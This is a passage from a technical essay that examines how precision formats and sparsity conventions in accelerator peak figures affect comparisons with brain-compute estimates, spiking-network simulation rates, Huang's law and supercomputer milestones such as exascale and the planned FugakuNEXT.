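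The B200's dense FP4 peak is four times its 16-bit peak, but at this exchange rate the real advantage would be about threefold. The result isn't very sensitive to γ, since the exchange rate is 0.86 at γ = 2 and 0.64 at γ = 4. But if the network's activations (the numbers that flow through it) are also in 4 bits and cause a separate loss of the same size, the rate for γ = 3 falls to 0.55 and the advantage to a factor of 2.2.

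The later work uses the same idea but reports different numbers. *QuEST* (2025), which presents a method for training with very few bits, fits a separate multiplier for each precision instead of assuming a curve. It finds 4 bits slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher precision. If the models are matched for memory, this implies that a 4-bit weight is worth more than a quarter of a 16-bit one, because a 4-bit model fits four times as many weights into the same memory.

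*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) includes the shared scale factors in P, so NVFP4 has 4.5 bits instead of 4. With γ = 3, this raises its exchange rate from 0.74 to 0.78.

There are good reasons not to treat any of these rates as a constant. The multiplier in *QuEST* is specific to the rounding method, so a better method changes the rate. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) applied the earlier law to training in floating-point formats and found large deviations, particularly at low precision. It also reports that, past some point, more training data can make a low-precision model worse. The formula above can't produce that result, because its L always falls as D grows. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) attempts a theory for a much simpler kind of model, and says that low-precision scaling is still understood mainly empirically.

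The exchange rate also applies to a network trained at low precision from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on, until extra training data makes the rounded model worse. Copying synaptic strengths from a real brain and then rounding them would be like rounding a finished model. If the strengths had only about 5 bits of detail, rounding them to 8 bits might not matter, but rounding them to 4 bits would probably lose some of that detail.

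### Neuron equations may need 32 bits

The case for wide formats is strongest for models that calculate each neuron's voltage from equations. A program solves the equations in small time steps, and each step changes the voltage very little. The Hodgkin–Huxley model at the top of Carlsmith's range uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

Suppose a neuron's voltage is −65 millivolts and should drift by 1 millivolt over the next 100 milliseconds. That takes 1,000 steps of 0.001 millivolts each. The gap between neighbouring values at this voltage depends on the format:

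| Format | Gap near 65 millivolts | Effect of adding 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.5 | None |
| FP16 | 0.06 | None |
| FP32 | 0.000008 | Correct to within 0.4% |

In either 16-bit format the voltage would never change, so a neuron that should fire might not. Halving the time step halves each change and requires another bit of precision. Slow processes require even more. A variable that takes about an hour to adjust, updated every millisecond, changes at each step by less than a three-millionth of the remaining distance, which is close to the limit of what FP32 can resolve.

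Representing timing can also take more than 8 bits. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, and specifying a time within one second to that precision takes 17 bits.

Programmers can avoid some of this by storing the voltage as its difference from the resting voltage, because FP16 has smaller gaps between smaller numbers. The 0.001-millivolt changes would then register until the difference reached 4 millivolts, although with large rounding errors. Programmers can also round up or down at random, or update slow variables less often. The simplest solution is to keep the voltage in FP32 and calculate the inputs from the synapses in a narrower format, much as training programs keep their master weights in FP32.

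The precision needed also depends on how exact the simulation has to be. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) in which changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. A rounding error that moves one spike could do the same, even in FP64. Matching every spike is therefore a poor test of whether a format is precise enough, and since the brain works despite its own noise, it presumably doesn't depend on exact spikes. A voltage that stops changing is a more serious fault than a misplaced spike, because it affects many neurons in the same direction and doesn't average out.

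The obvious test is to take a simulated nervous system that behaves like the real animal and reduce its precision until the behaviour changes. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had such a simulation, even for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Until someone runs such a test, the argument for FP32 applies to particular ways of solving the equations, and how much precision the brain's tasks need remains uncertain.

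How much of a brain estimate would need the wider format depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith's middle option, a model by Izhikevich, takes about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 for simple synapses. If the neuron equations need FP32 and the synapses need 8 bits, between half and 99 per cent of the operations would be in FP32. His least demanding option, a threshold unit at 100 FLOP/s per neuron, has no voltage equation to solve in small steps, so 8 bits might be enough for nearly everything except the running sums.

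## Does the brain's sparse firing justify using the sparse figure?

A spike lasts about a millisecond, so at Carlsmith's firing rates, at most about one neuron in a thousand in a human brain is firing at any moment. This makes a chip's sparse figure seem like the natural one to compare with the brain, which has far more zeros than the half that the figure requires.

The brain's sparse firing doesn't justify using the sparse figure, because the usual brain estimate already leaves out the time when neurons are silent, and the 2:4 pattern can skip only a small part of that time. The sparse firing itself is well supported. Carlsmith cites Lennie (2003), who used the brain's energy supply to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

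### What counts as a zero

A brain model has two kinds of zero. Most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them, and most synapses receive no spike in a given millisecond. An estimate can include both kinds, one or neither.

| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of neurons in every millisecond | 10^11 × 10^11 × 1,000 | 10^25 |
| Every synapse in every millisecond | 10^14 to 10^15 × 1,000 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
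| Every spike through a synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 × 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 |

The top row is the work a matrix unit would do if a programmer gave it the whole brain as one matrix. Nobody offers that as a brain estimate. Carlsmith's range for synapses starts from the bottom row. It relies on what he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption", that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. He says that if the assumption is wrong, the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude. In the table it rises by a factor of 1,000 at one spike per second and 10,000 at 0.1 spikes per second.

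The assumption is reasonable for a synapse whose strength is constant between spikes, but it could fail if the strength keeps changing, as it might in a detailed model of learning. It also fails for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one neuron to another. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that a model could update electrical synapses at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, they would then make up most of the count unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith guesses that they add little, mainly because experts treat their role as minor.

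Carlsmith's estimate also includes computation done while neurons are silent, because a neuron model has to check whether to fire even when no input has arrived. A simple "integrate-and-fire" model, which adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to between 5×10^14 and 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s, however rarely they fire.

### Discounting the same zeros twice

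Suppose a brain model has 10^15 synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second, and each spike takes one addition. Counting spikes gives a requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, at 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity, so it seems to match the model.

But the spike count includes no skipped operations, and the chip carries out only 5×10^14 operations per second. Half of those are multiplications, which the model doesn't need, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, and multiplying a weight by 1 changes nothing. That leaves at most 2.5×10^14 useful additions per second, a quarter of what the model requires.

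If the chip's figure counts skipped zeros as operations, the brain's figure must count them too. The model then needs 10^18 operations per second, a thousand times the DGX Spark's sparse figure.

### One spike among a thousand neurons

We could instead start from the time-step count and ask whether 2:4 sparsity helps a chip do the computation it counts. If 1,000 neurons all connect to the same 100 neurons, and only one of the 1,000 fires in a given millisecond, the input for that millisecond is a list of 999 zeros and a single 1.

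A dense multiplication uses all 100,000 weights. In 2:4 mode, the chip divides the input into 250 groups of four and has to keep two entries from each, even if the group has no spike, so 499 of the 500 entries it keeps are zero. A program written for spikes looks up the neuron that fired and adds its 100 weights to the receiving neurons.

| Method | Work carried out | Work on NVIDIA's count |
|---|---|---|
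| Dense matrix | 100,000 multiply-accumulates | 200,000 operations |
| 2:4 sparse matrix | 50,000 multiply-accumulates | 200,000 operations |
| List of spikes | 100 additions | – |

Spikes nearly always fit the pattern of at most two nonzero values in each group of four. If neurons fire independently, the chance that three or more in a group fire in the same millisecond is about 4 in a billion. But the pattern gains only a factor of two, even if no neuron fires, while a list of spikes gains a factor of a thousand. The spikes also come from different neurons at each step, so the chip has to find them every time, whereas NVIDIA designed its pre-Rubin chips for zeros that stay in place.

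Carlsmith considers multiplying by zero an engineering problem that better hardware could solve, and cites the chip maker Cerebras, which designs its chips with this problem in mind. A chip that skipped every zero, wherever it fell, would suit spikes much better than a 2:4 chip does, but NVIDIA's sparse figure doesn't measure that ability.

A real test network, the cortical microcircuit, also has the other kind of zero, since only about one pair of neurons in twenty has a synapse. The microcircuit is a standard model of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 77,169 neurons and about 3×10^8 synapses, with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

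Stored as a full BF16 matrix, the network takes up 12 gigabytes. An H100 at its dense peak would do the arithmetic for one step in about 12 microseconds, eight times faster than real time, but reading the matrix from main memory would take 3.6 milliseconds, 36 times slower than real time. If the weights fitted the 2:4 pattern, the format would shrink the matrix to nine sixteenths of its size, and reading it would be 20 times slower than real time.

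The chip can't avoid this by reading the weights once for many steps, the way it reads them once for many users of a language model. In the microcircuit, a spike can affect another neuron after only 0.1 milliseconds, so the program must finish each step before starting the next. The chip could reuse the weights if it ran many copies of the same brain model together, but that is a different task from running one copy.

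### How many spikes through synapses can GPUs deliver?

Programs for brain simulation don't use full matrices. They store only the synapses that exist and add weights only when a spike arrives. Their speed can be compared directly with a spike count. In the microcircuit, neurons fire 3.2 times per second on average and have 3,880 synapses each, so every simulated second contains

77,169 × 3,880 × 3.2 ≈ 9.6×10^8 spikes through synapses.

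Schöfmann and colleagues list a result in which GeNN, a GPU simulator, ran the network 3.7 times faster than real time on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. Their own program ran it 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore IPUs, which are AI chips that keep memory next to each core.

In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report simulating 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes the same run. They give the machine's theoretical peak as 126 petaFLOP/s, or 9 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is probably an FP32 vector figure. The other peaks in the table are also FP32 figures, calculated from core counts and clock speeds.

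| Hardware | Synapses | Spikes per neuron per second | Speed against real time | Spikes through synapses per second | Peak FLOP per spike through synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 3×10^8 | 3.2 | 3.7 times faster | 3.6×10^9 | 23,000 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 3×10^8 | 3.2 | 22.7 times faster | 2.2×10^10 | 16,000 |
| 14,012 GPUs | 4.8×10^13 | 7 | 65 times slower | 5.1×10^12 | 25,000 |
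| 14,012 GPUs | 4.8×10^13 | 15 | 79 times slower | 9.1×10^12 | 14,000 |
| 14,012 GPUs | 4.8×10^13 | 30 | 119 times slower | 1.2×10^13 | 10,000 |

The last column is the peak divided by the measured rate. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, while these machines could in theory have done 10,000 to 25,000 FLOP in the time each one took. Using the 16-bit matrix peak, or a sparse one, would make the gap wider still. (The human-scale rates are approximate, because they assume that neurons with many synapses fire as often as the rest.)

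*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Its model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, with 24 billion synapses, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100s. Even if the model's neurons averaged ten spikes per second, which the paper gives as roughly the upper end for cortical neurons, the machine would have had about 31,000 FLOP of FP32 peak available for each spike through a synapse.

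They have also simulated a simpler network with 2.6×10^12 synapses on 1,024 A100s. Its neurons fire about 8 times per second, so 2×10^13 spikes pass through synapses in each simulated second, which is just inside Carlsmith's range. Running the network in real time would require each A100 to deliver 2×10^10 spikes through synapses per second, nearly six times the rate achieved on the RTX 4090. They project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network with 10^14 synapses.

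Golosio and colleagues say that the Digital Brain, a project that simulates up to 10^10 neurons on thousands of GPUs, doesn't store individual synapses. If this applies to the human-scale run, its rates aren't quite comparable with the others. However, Lu and colleagues describe tables with a weight for each connection. Their GPUs have only 4.7 bytes of memory per synapse in total, compared with the 7 that Schöfmann and colleagues use, so the table entries must have been very compact.

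### Why the rates are so low

Lu and colleagues measured the parts of their program separately. At 7 spikes per second, each GPU updated the synaptic currents, a regular calculation done for every neuron, at about 150 gigaFLOP/s, or 1.7 per cent of its peak. It added up the spikes from neurons on the same GPU at 2.2 gigaFLOP/s, or 0.02 per cent. They attribute the gap between actual and peak speed to the sparsity of the spikes. A GPU fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together, so most of each fetch is wasted when the numbers a program needs are scattered.

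Their program also takes time to simulate neurons that aren't firing. When the firing rate rose from 7 to 30 spikes per second, the time needed to simulate one second rose only from 65 to 119 seconds. A straight line through those two results implies that it would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired. At one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same line gives 130,000 peak FLOP for each spike through a synapse. So a low firing rate, which makes the sparse figure seem attractive, would make this program use its hardware less efficiently.

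On the IPUs, delivering spikes is the slowest part of the program and updating the neurons is the fastest. Each arriving spike leads to a different list of synapses, and the program adds each weight to a memory slot that depends on the receiving neuron and the delay. Schöfmann and colleagues couldn't combine these additions into vector instructions, so the chip does them one at a time. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 halved their memory use but didn't speed up the program, because realigning the shorter numbers took time. A peak figure that doubles each time the number of bits is halved is therefore a poor guide to this kind of work.

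Unpredictable spikes also leave some cores idle while others finish. The program's 35,328 threads each deliver an average of 2.7 spikes through synapses per step. The busiest thread delivers an estimated 5 to 14 times as many, depending on how the program divides up the network, and all the others have to wait for it. Doubling the number of IPUs to eight made the simulation slower, because the network was too small to benefit.

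These rates could improve a lot. If a program reads 7 bytes per synapse and makes no other use of main memory, an H100's bandwidth would allow 4.8×10^11 spikes through synapses per second, over 100 times the RTX 4090's measured rate. That is still only one spike through a synapse per 140 FLOP of the H100's FP32 vector peak, and one per 2,000 FLOP of its dense BF16 peak.

### Could a dense network do the same job?

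A good reply is that an artificial system doesn't have to imitate spikes and could do the same tasks with dense matrices. In that case, the slow rates of spiking simulators are weak evidence about whether the hardware is sufficient, and the right figure for the compute it supplies is the dense peak, adjusted for the throughput programs sustain.

I think this reply is largely correct, but it makes the spike count evidence for a different claim, namely that 10^13 to 10^15 well-placed additions per second could reproduce the signals at synapses. The count doesn't show that the same number of operations would be enough in a dense network. A dense network with as many connections as the brain, each used ten times per second, would need 2×10^15 to 2×10^16 FLOP/s, or 20 to 200 times the spike count. It could match the spike count only by having far fewer connections or using them less often.

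An artificial network might well manage with fewer FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that Eric Drexler (2019) compared the FLOP/s of deep networks for vision, speech recognition and translation with the brain, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably sufficient. Because this kind of evidence comes from artificial networks, it is much better suited to comparison with a dense peak than a spike count is. We still don't know whether such networks can do everything the brain does with 10^15 FLOP/s.

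The brain's sparse firing does not justify doubling the peak figure. Whether the sparse figure applies depends on the zeros in the artificial network, so the answer would be the same even if real neurons fired a hundred times a second.

### Matching the count to the chip

A time-step count includes the steps when neurons are silent, so it should be compared with a dense peak, which counts every operation the chip does. At one FLOP per step, the count is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the dense BF16 peak of about 100 to 1,000 H100s. That assumes a program can arrange the synapses into matrices without adding many zeros for the missing connections. If it can't, the FP32 vector peak is more suitable, and the number of H100s rises to between 1,500 and 15,000.

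A count of the brain's spikes through synapses excludes the moments when synapses are silent, so it should be compared with the measured rate at which a GPU processes such spikes. At the RTX 4090's measured rate, processing 10^13 to 10^15 of them per second takes about 2,800 to 280,000 GPUs. Dividing the same count by the card's FP32 peak, at one FLOP per spike through a synapse, gives a range from an eighth of a GPU to 12 GPUs.

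## How far do the conventions move the date of brain-equivalent hardware?

A single accelerator reached 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, in May 2020 if we count 8-bit integer operations and include the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even NVIDIA's 2026 chip, Rubin, is far below that figure if we count FP32 operations on vector units, or FP64 operations on any unit.

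### The first accelerator at 10^15

| Convention | First accelerator at 10^15 | Date | Peak (10^15 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, sparse | A100 | May 2020 | 1.25 |
| INT8, dense | H100 | September 2022 | 1.98 |
| FP8, dense | H100 | September 2022 | 1.98 |
| 16-bit, sparse | H100 | September 2022 | 1.98 |
| 16-bit, dense | MI300X | December 2023 | 1.3 |
| TF32, sparse | MI300X | December 2023 | 1.3 |
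| TF32, dense | B200 | March 2024 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| FP4, dense | B200 | March 2024 | 9 to 10 |
| FP32, vector | none found | – | 0.16 (MI300X) |
| FP64, hardware | none found | – | 0.16 (MI300X, matrix units) |

The dates come from Epoch AI's list of machine-learning hardware, which runs to October 2025. Some are announcement dates and others are closer to the start of sales. For example, the B200's date is when NVIDIA announced it, in March 2024, but the H100's is six months after its announcement. The table leaves out Cerebras's wafer-scale processors, each of which has more than fifty times the area of a large GPU die. Including them would probably move some of the dates earlier.

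The FP4 row has a late date because no accelerator in the table had FP4 units before the B200, which exceeded the threshold about tenfold.

Two of the dates can change because of rounding or a missing label. The H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, about 1 per cent short of the required 1 petaFLOP/s. A slide in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote by NVIDIA's chief scientist, rounds it up to 1 petaFLOP/s. The slide also gives 1 petaFLOP/s for TF32, without the "dense/sparse" label that it puts on the other formats. That is the sparse figure, and the dense one is 495 teraFLOP/s. Anyone who took the slide's TF32 figure as dense would put the TF32 date in 2022 instead of 2024.

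The dense 16-bit date also depends on which chips we include. Epoch AI lists the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, at 10^15 FLOP/s in August 2022. Doubling its TF32 entry of 5.1×10^14 suggests an unrounded 16-bit peak of about 1.02×10^15. The listing doesn't show that customers could buy the chip, so the table uses AMD's MI300X instead. Including the BR100 would move the date nearly sixteen months earlier, to a month before the H100, and would also make the BR100 the chip in the dense INT8 row.

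The BR100 also has the highest FP32 figure in the list, 2.6×10^14, which is about a quarter of the 10^15 threshold. Rubin's FP32 vector peak is half the BR100's, and even its emulated FP32 and FP64 matrix rates are below the threshold.

### Ten times lower and ten times higher

Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, so other thresholds are just as defensible.

| Dense convention | 10^14 | 10^16 |
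|---|---|---|
| INT8 or FP8 | RTX 2080 Ti, September 2018 | Rubin, 2026 |
| 16-bit | V100, June 2017 | not reached (Rubin: 4×10^15) |
| TF32 | A100, May 2020 | not reached (Rubin: 2×10^15) |
| FP32, vector | MI300A, January 2023 | not reached |
| FP4 | – | B200, March 2024, or B300, August 2025 |

At 10^14, the 16-bit date comes before the 8-bit one, although 8-bit arithmetic is usually faster. NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores multiplied only 16-bit numbers, so 8-bit integers had to wait for the next generation. Google's first TPU came close in 2015, with 9.2×10^13 OP/s in INT8. (The BR100 would again be earlier in the FP32 row, by about four months.)

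The FP4 entry for 10^16 has two dates because the B200 reaches that threshold in NVIDIA's rack version but falls just short in the server version. With sparsity, both versions exceed it easily. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives 2×10^16 for the B200 in sparse FP4 and 1.4×10^16 for the B300 in dense FP4.

No single one of these accelerators reaches 10^17 FLOP/s. Reaching that rate takes two Rubins in sparse FP4, three in dense FP4, six in FP8, 25 in BF16, about 770 in FP32 on vector units and about 3,000 in FP64.

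### From a ratio to a number of years

A simple formula turns the ratio between two conventions into a difference in dates. Suppose a chip's peak is P under convention A and r times as high under convention B, and that both grow by a fraction g each year. They reach a brain estimate T at times t_A and t_B, where

P × (1 + g)^t_A = T and r × P × (1 + g)^t_B = T.

Dividing one equation by the other gives (1 + g)^(t_A − t_B) = r, and therefore

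t_A − t_B = ln(r) ÷ ln(1 + g).

Changing the convention moves the date by the same number of years whether the brain needs 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s, because the brain estimate T cancels out.

The shift in the date depends heavily on how fast performance grows. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown by 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 62.3 per cent a year for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The table shows the shift at both rates.

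| Change | Factor r | Years at 36% | Years at 62.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense to sparse | 2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit to FP4, both dense (B200) | 4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| FP64 vector to 16-bit matrix (V100) | 16 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| FP32 vector to dense FP8 (H100) | 30 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| FP64 vector to sparse FP8 (H100) | 116 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17 | 10,000 | 30 | 19 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) makes a similar calculation. It gives average speed-ups over FP32 ranging from about 5 times for TF32 to 18 times for INT4, and equates such speed-ups to 3 to 9 years of progress. With the paper's doubling time of 2.3 years, the formula gives 5.3 years for a factor of 5 and 9.6 years for a factor of 18, so the paper's lower figure of 3 years looks too low.

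Real chips follow the formula only loosely. The step from sparse to dense INT8 moved the date by 28 months, from the A100 to the H100, almost exactly the predicted 2.3 years. But the H100 fell short of 10^15 in dense 16-bit arithmetic by a margin equivalent to 13 days under the formula, and the MI300X came almost 15 months later. Manufacturers release a new generation only every year or two, so a small difference in the count can delay the date by a whole generation, and a larger one may not change it. Sparse 16-bit and dense FP8, for instance, have the same date because the H100 was the first to reach the threshold in both.

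The formula also fails if one of the formats stops improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 performance grew by 40.1 per cent a year on GPUs with many FP64 units. At that rate, starting from the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s in 2022, it would reach 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2030. But Rubin, four years after the H100, has 33 teraFLOP/s, so there is little reason to expect FP64 to reach 10^15 at all on NVIDIA's current course.

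### Compared with the uncertainty about the brain

Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, or 30 years of growth at Epoch AI's rate. Choosing a sparse figure over a dense one moves the date by 2.3 years, so uncertainty about the brain matters much more than that choice. The full range of figures on the H100 datasheet equals 15.5 years of growth, about half as much as the brain range. On Blackwell Ultra, the dense FP4 peak is 10,800 times the FP64 peak, a slightly wider span than Carlsmith's whole range.

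We can also express the effect as a change in the probability that a chip is fast enough. For a model with every neuron and synapse, Carlsmith gives a 45 per cent probability that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and a 30 per cent probability that the minimum is between 10^15 and 10^17. If we spread that 30 per cent evenly over the two powers of ten, doubling a chip's figure within that range adds 4.5 percentage points, and multiplying it by 16 adds 18. A change of 4.5 points is small given how rough the probabilities are, but 18 points could change a conclusion.

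An error in the brain estimate could move the date in either direction, but choosing the largest peak figure always moves it earlier. Anyone with a datasheet can avoid that second error.

The dates still vary widely within a single convention. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's P100 passed 10^13 FLOP/s in April 2016, counting its vector units because it had no matrix units. Rubin's successors would reach 10^17 FLOP/s in about 2036 if throughput grows by 36 per cent a year, or in about 2033 if it grows by 62.3 per cent. In sparse FP4, Rubin already reaches 5×10^16 FLOP/s, so its successors would reach 10^17 in 2028 at 36 per cent a year.

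### Why Huang's law is too steep

A forecast can also go wrong because its trend line switches conventions partway. If the early points are FP16 figures and the later ones are FP4, the line rises faster than performance in either format, and the error grows with every year of the projection.

The best-known example is Huang's law, a description of how fast AI chips improve, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Versions of the law give different rates. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article by Christopher Mims, which says that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. Doubling every two years is growth of 41 per cent a year. But Dally's slides show a 317-fold gain over about the same period, from 2012 to 2020, which is a doubling roughly every year. The last data point in the slides is the A100's INT8 figure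 with sparsity.

At the Computex trade show in 2024, NVIDIA presented a thousandfold performance gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace this to two figures, 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16 for the P100 in 2016 and 20,000 in sparse FP4 for the B200 in 2024. These figures imply growth of 138 per cent a year, which they call an overestimate. They collected data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released since 2007 and fitted an exponential curve to the peak figures in each format.

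| Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| FP16, sparse from 2020 | 73% | 1.3 years |
| FP32, including TF32, dense | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Huang's law, FP16 to sparse FP4 | 138% | 0.8 years |

Their main objection to projecting Huang's law into the 2030s is that this assumes the number of bits per value will keep falling, and it can't fall much further. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

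We can remove the changes of convention from the 2024 version one at a time:

| Comparison | Start (teraFLOP/s) | End (teraFLOP/s) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | 19 (P100, 2016) | 20,000 (B200, 2024) | 138% |
| Without skipped zeros | 19 | 10,000 | 119% |
| 16-bit at both ends | 19 | 2,500 | 84% |
| 16-bit matrix units at both ends | 125 (V100, 2017) | 2,500 | 53% |
| The same, per die | 125 | 1,250 | 39% |

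The last rate is reassuringly close to Epoch AI's 36 per cent, but it rests on only two chips. The P100 had no matrix units, so even an all-16-bit comparison that starts in 2016 includes the one-off gain from adding them.

The rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues report include the same one-off gain. Their 16-bit series uses FP32 figures for chips older than the P100, then moves to FP16 vector units and finally to Tensor Cores. Their FP32 series moves from true FP32 to the less precise TF32. They defend combining vector and matrix units because both compete for space on the chip. That makes sense for measuring how much faster matrix multiplication has become, but NVIDIA can't introduce matrix units a second time. Epoch AI keeps the units separate and includes chips from other makers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues give its rates as 36 per cent for 16-bit formats and 28 per cent for FP32. I would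 use these lower rates for a forecast because they include fewer one-off gains.

NVIDIA's own account of its progress also attributes much of the gain to changes in what it counts. Dally divides a thousandfold improvement in ten years, from the K20X to the H100, as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to 8 bits | about 16 |
| Complex instructions, including those for matrix units | about 12.5 |
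| Manufacturing process | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

The factor of 16 from using a quarter of the bits fits the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. Formats and sparsity together account for a factor of 32, which would take 11 years at 36 per cent growth a year. The remaining factor of 31 over ten years amounts to growth of 41 per cent a year. The manufacturing process alone gives less than 10 per cent a year. Epoch AI likewise attributes about half of the overall improvement since the new formats arrived to number formats and tensor cores.

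Huang's law still has some value as a record of the past. A company that moved its models from FP16 to sparse FP4 without losing accuracy did get a much faster chip, and didn't care how much of the gain came from the format. The objection applies to using the law as a forecast, or as a measure of progress for a brain model that can't run at four-bit precision.

Rubin, which NVIDIA launched in January 2026, is an early test of the 2024 version of the law. Continuing the law from the B200's announcement in March 2024 gives a sparse FP4 peak of about 95 petaFLOP/s by Rubin's launch, but the actual figure is 50. Over those 22 months, peak throughput grew by 30 per cent a year in BF16, 66 per cent in sparse FP4 and 101 per cent in dense FP4, so keeping to one format doesn't guarantee a stable rate either. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that FP8 and FP4 trends can be inferred from FP16, since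 halving the bits usually doubles the speed. On Rubin, however, going from BF16 to FP8 multiplies the speed by 4.4.

### Was the first exascale computer built in 2018 or 2022?

A similar dispute has already arisen over when supercomputers first reached exascale, or 10^18 operations per second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory introduced Summit in 2018 with more than 27,000 V100 GPUs, which gave it a 16-bit matrix peak of about 3.4×10^18 FLOP/s. That year, Oak Ridge reported that a genomics program had reached 1.88 exaOP/s on Summit in mixed precision. But the usual date for the first exascale computer is 2022, when Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, achieved 1.10 exaFLOP/s on Linpack in FP64.

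| Machine and convention | Year | 10^18 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, 16-bit peak | 2018 | 3.4 |
| Summit, genomics program in mixed precision | 2018 | 1.88 |
| Summit, HPL-AI | 2019 | 0.445 |
| Summit, FP64 peak | 2018 | 0.2 |
| Summit, Linpack in FP64 | 2019 | 0.149 |
| Fugaku, 16-bit peak | 2020 | 2.15 |
| Frontier, Linpack in FP64 | 2022 | 1.10 |

*World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record*, an NVIDIA post by Buck, reports Summit's HPL-AI result as "nearly half an exaflops". HPL-AI solves a system of linear equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer. Summit solved more than 10 million equations in 26 minutes, compared with the 77 minutes the FP64 version would have taken. Solving n equations by the standard method takes about 2n³/3 FLOP, or 6.7×10^20 for 10 million. Dividing by 26 minutes gives 4.3×10^17 FLOP/s, close to the reported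 4.45×10^17. The score therefore counts the operations the standard method would need, much as NVIDIA's figures for emulated FP64 do.

Each date is correct under its own counting convention. In 2019, reaching exascale in FP64 required 6.7 times Summit's Linpack speed. At 36 per cent growth a year, the date-shift formula gives a delay of 6.2 years, but Frontier reached exascale in three. A laboratory can buy a larger machine as well as wait for faster chips, so growth rates for single chips give dates that are too late for whole supercomputers.

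### Which formats does "zetta-scale" assume?

The next round number is 10^21, or one zettaFLOP/s. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, is developing a successor with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for about 2030. RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT*, the project's web page, promises "the world's first zetta-scale performance in AI (FP8)". Kondo (2025), in *理化学研究所、富士通およびNVIDIAとの国際連携による「富岳NEXT」開発体制を始動*, gives these minimum targets for its GPUs:

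| Convention | Target (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| FP64, vector | 2.6 |
| FP16 or BF16, matrix | 150 |
| FP8, matrix, dense | 300 |
| FP8, matrix, sparse | 600 |

The largest target is 0.6 zettaFLOP/s in sparse FP8, which counts operations on zeros that the hardware skips. The targets are minimums and the finished machine may exceed them, but for now "zetta-scale" is accurate only to the order of magnitude, and only in sparse FP8. The FP64 target is 230 times smaller.

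RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) also sets a target of at least 50 exaFLOP/s of effective performance in AI work. That is a third of the 16-bit target, a sixth of the dense FP8 target and a twelfth of the sparse one.

The comparisons with Fugaku also mix conventions. A slide by Matsuoka (2025), who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, shows AI hardware performance rising up to 300-fold. This factor is consistent with dividing the slide's 600 exaFLOP/s in sparse FP8 by 2.0 exaFLOP/s for Fugaku, which has no FP8 units. Kondo compares 16-bit peaks and gets a factor of 70.

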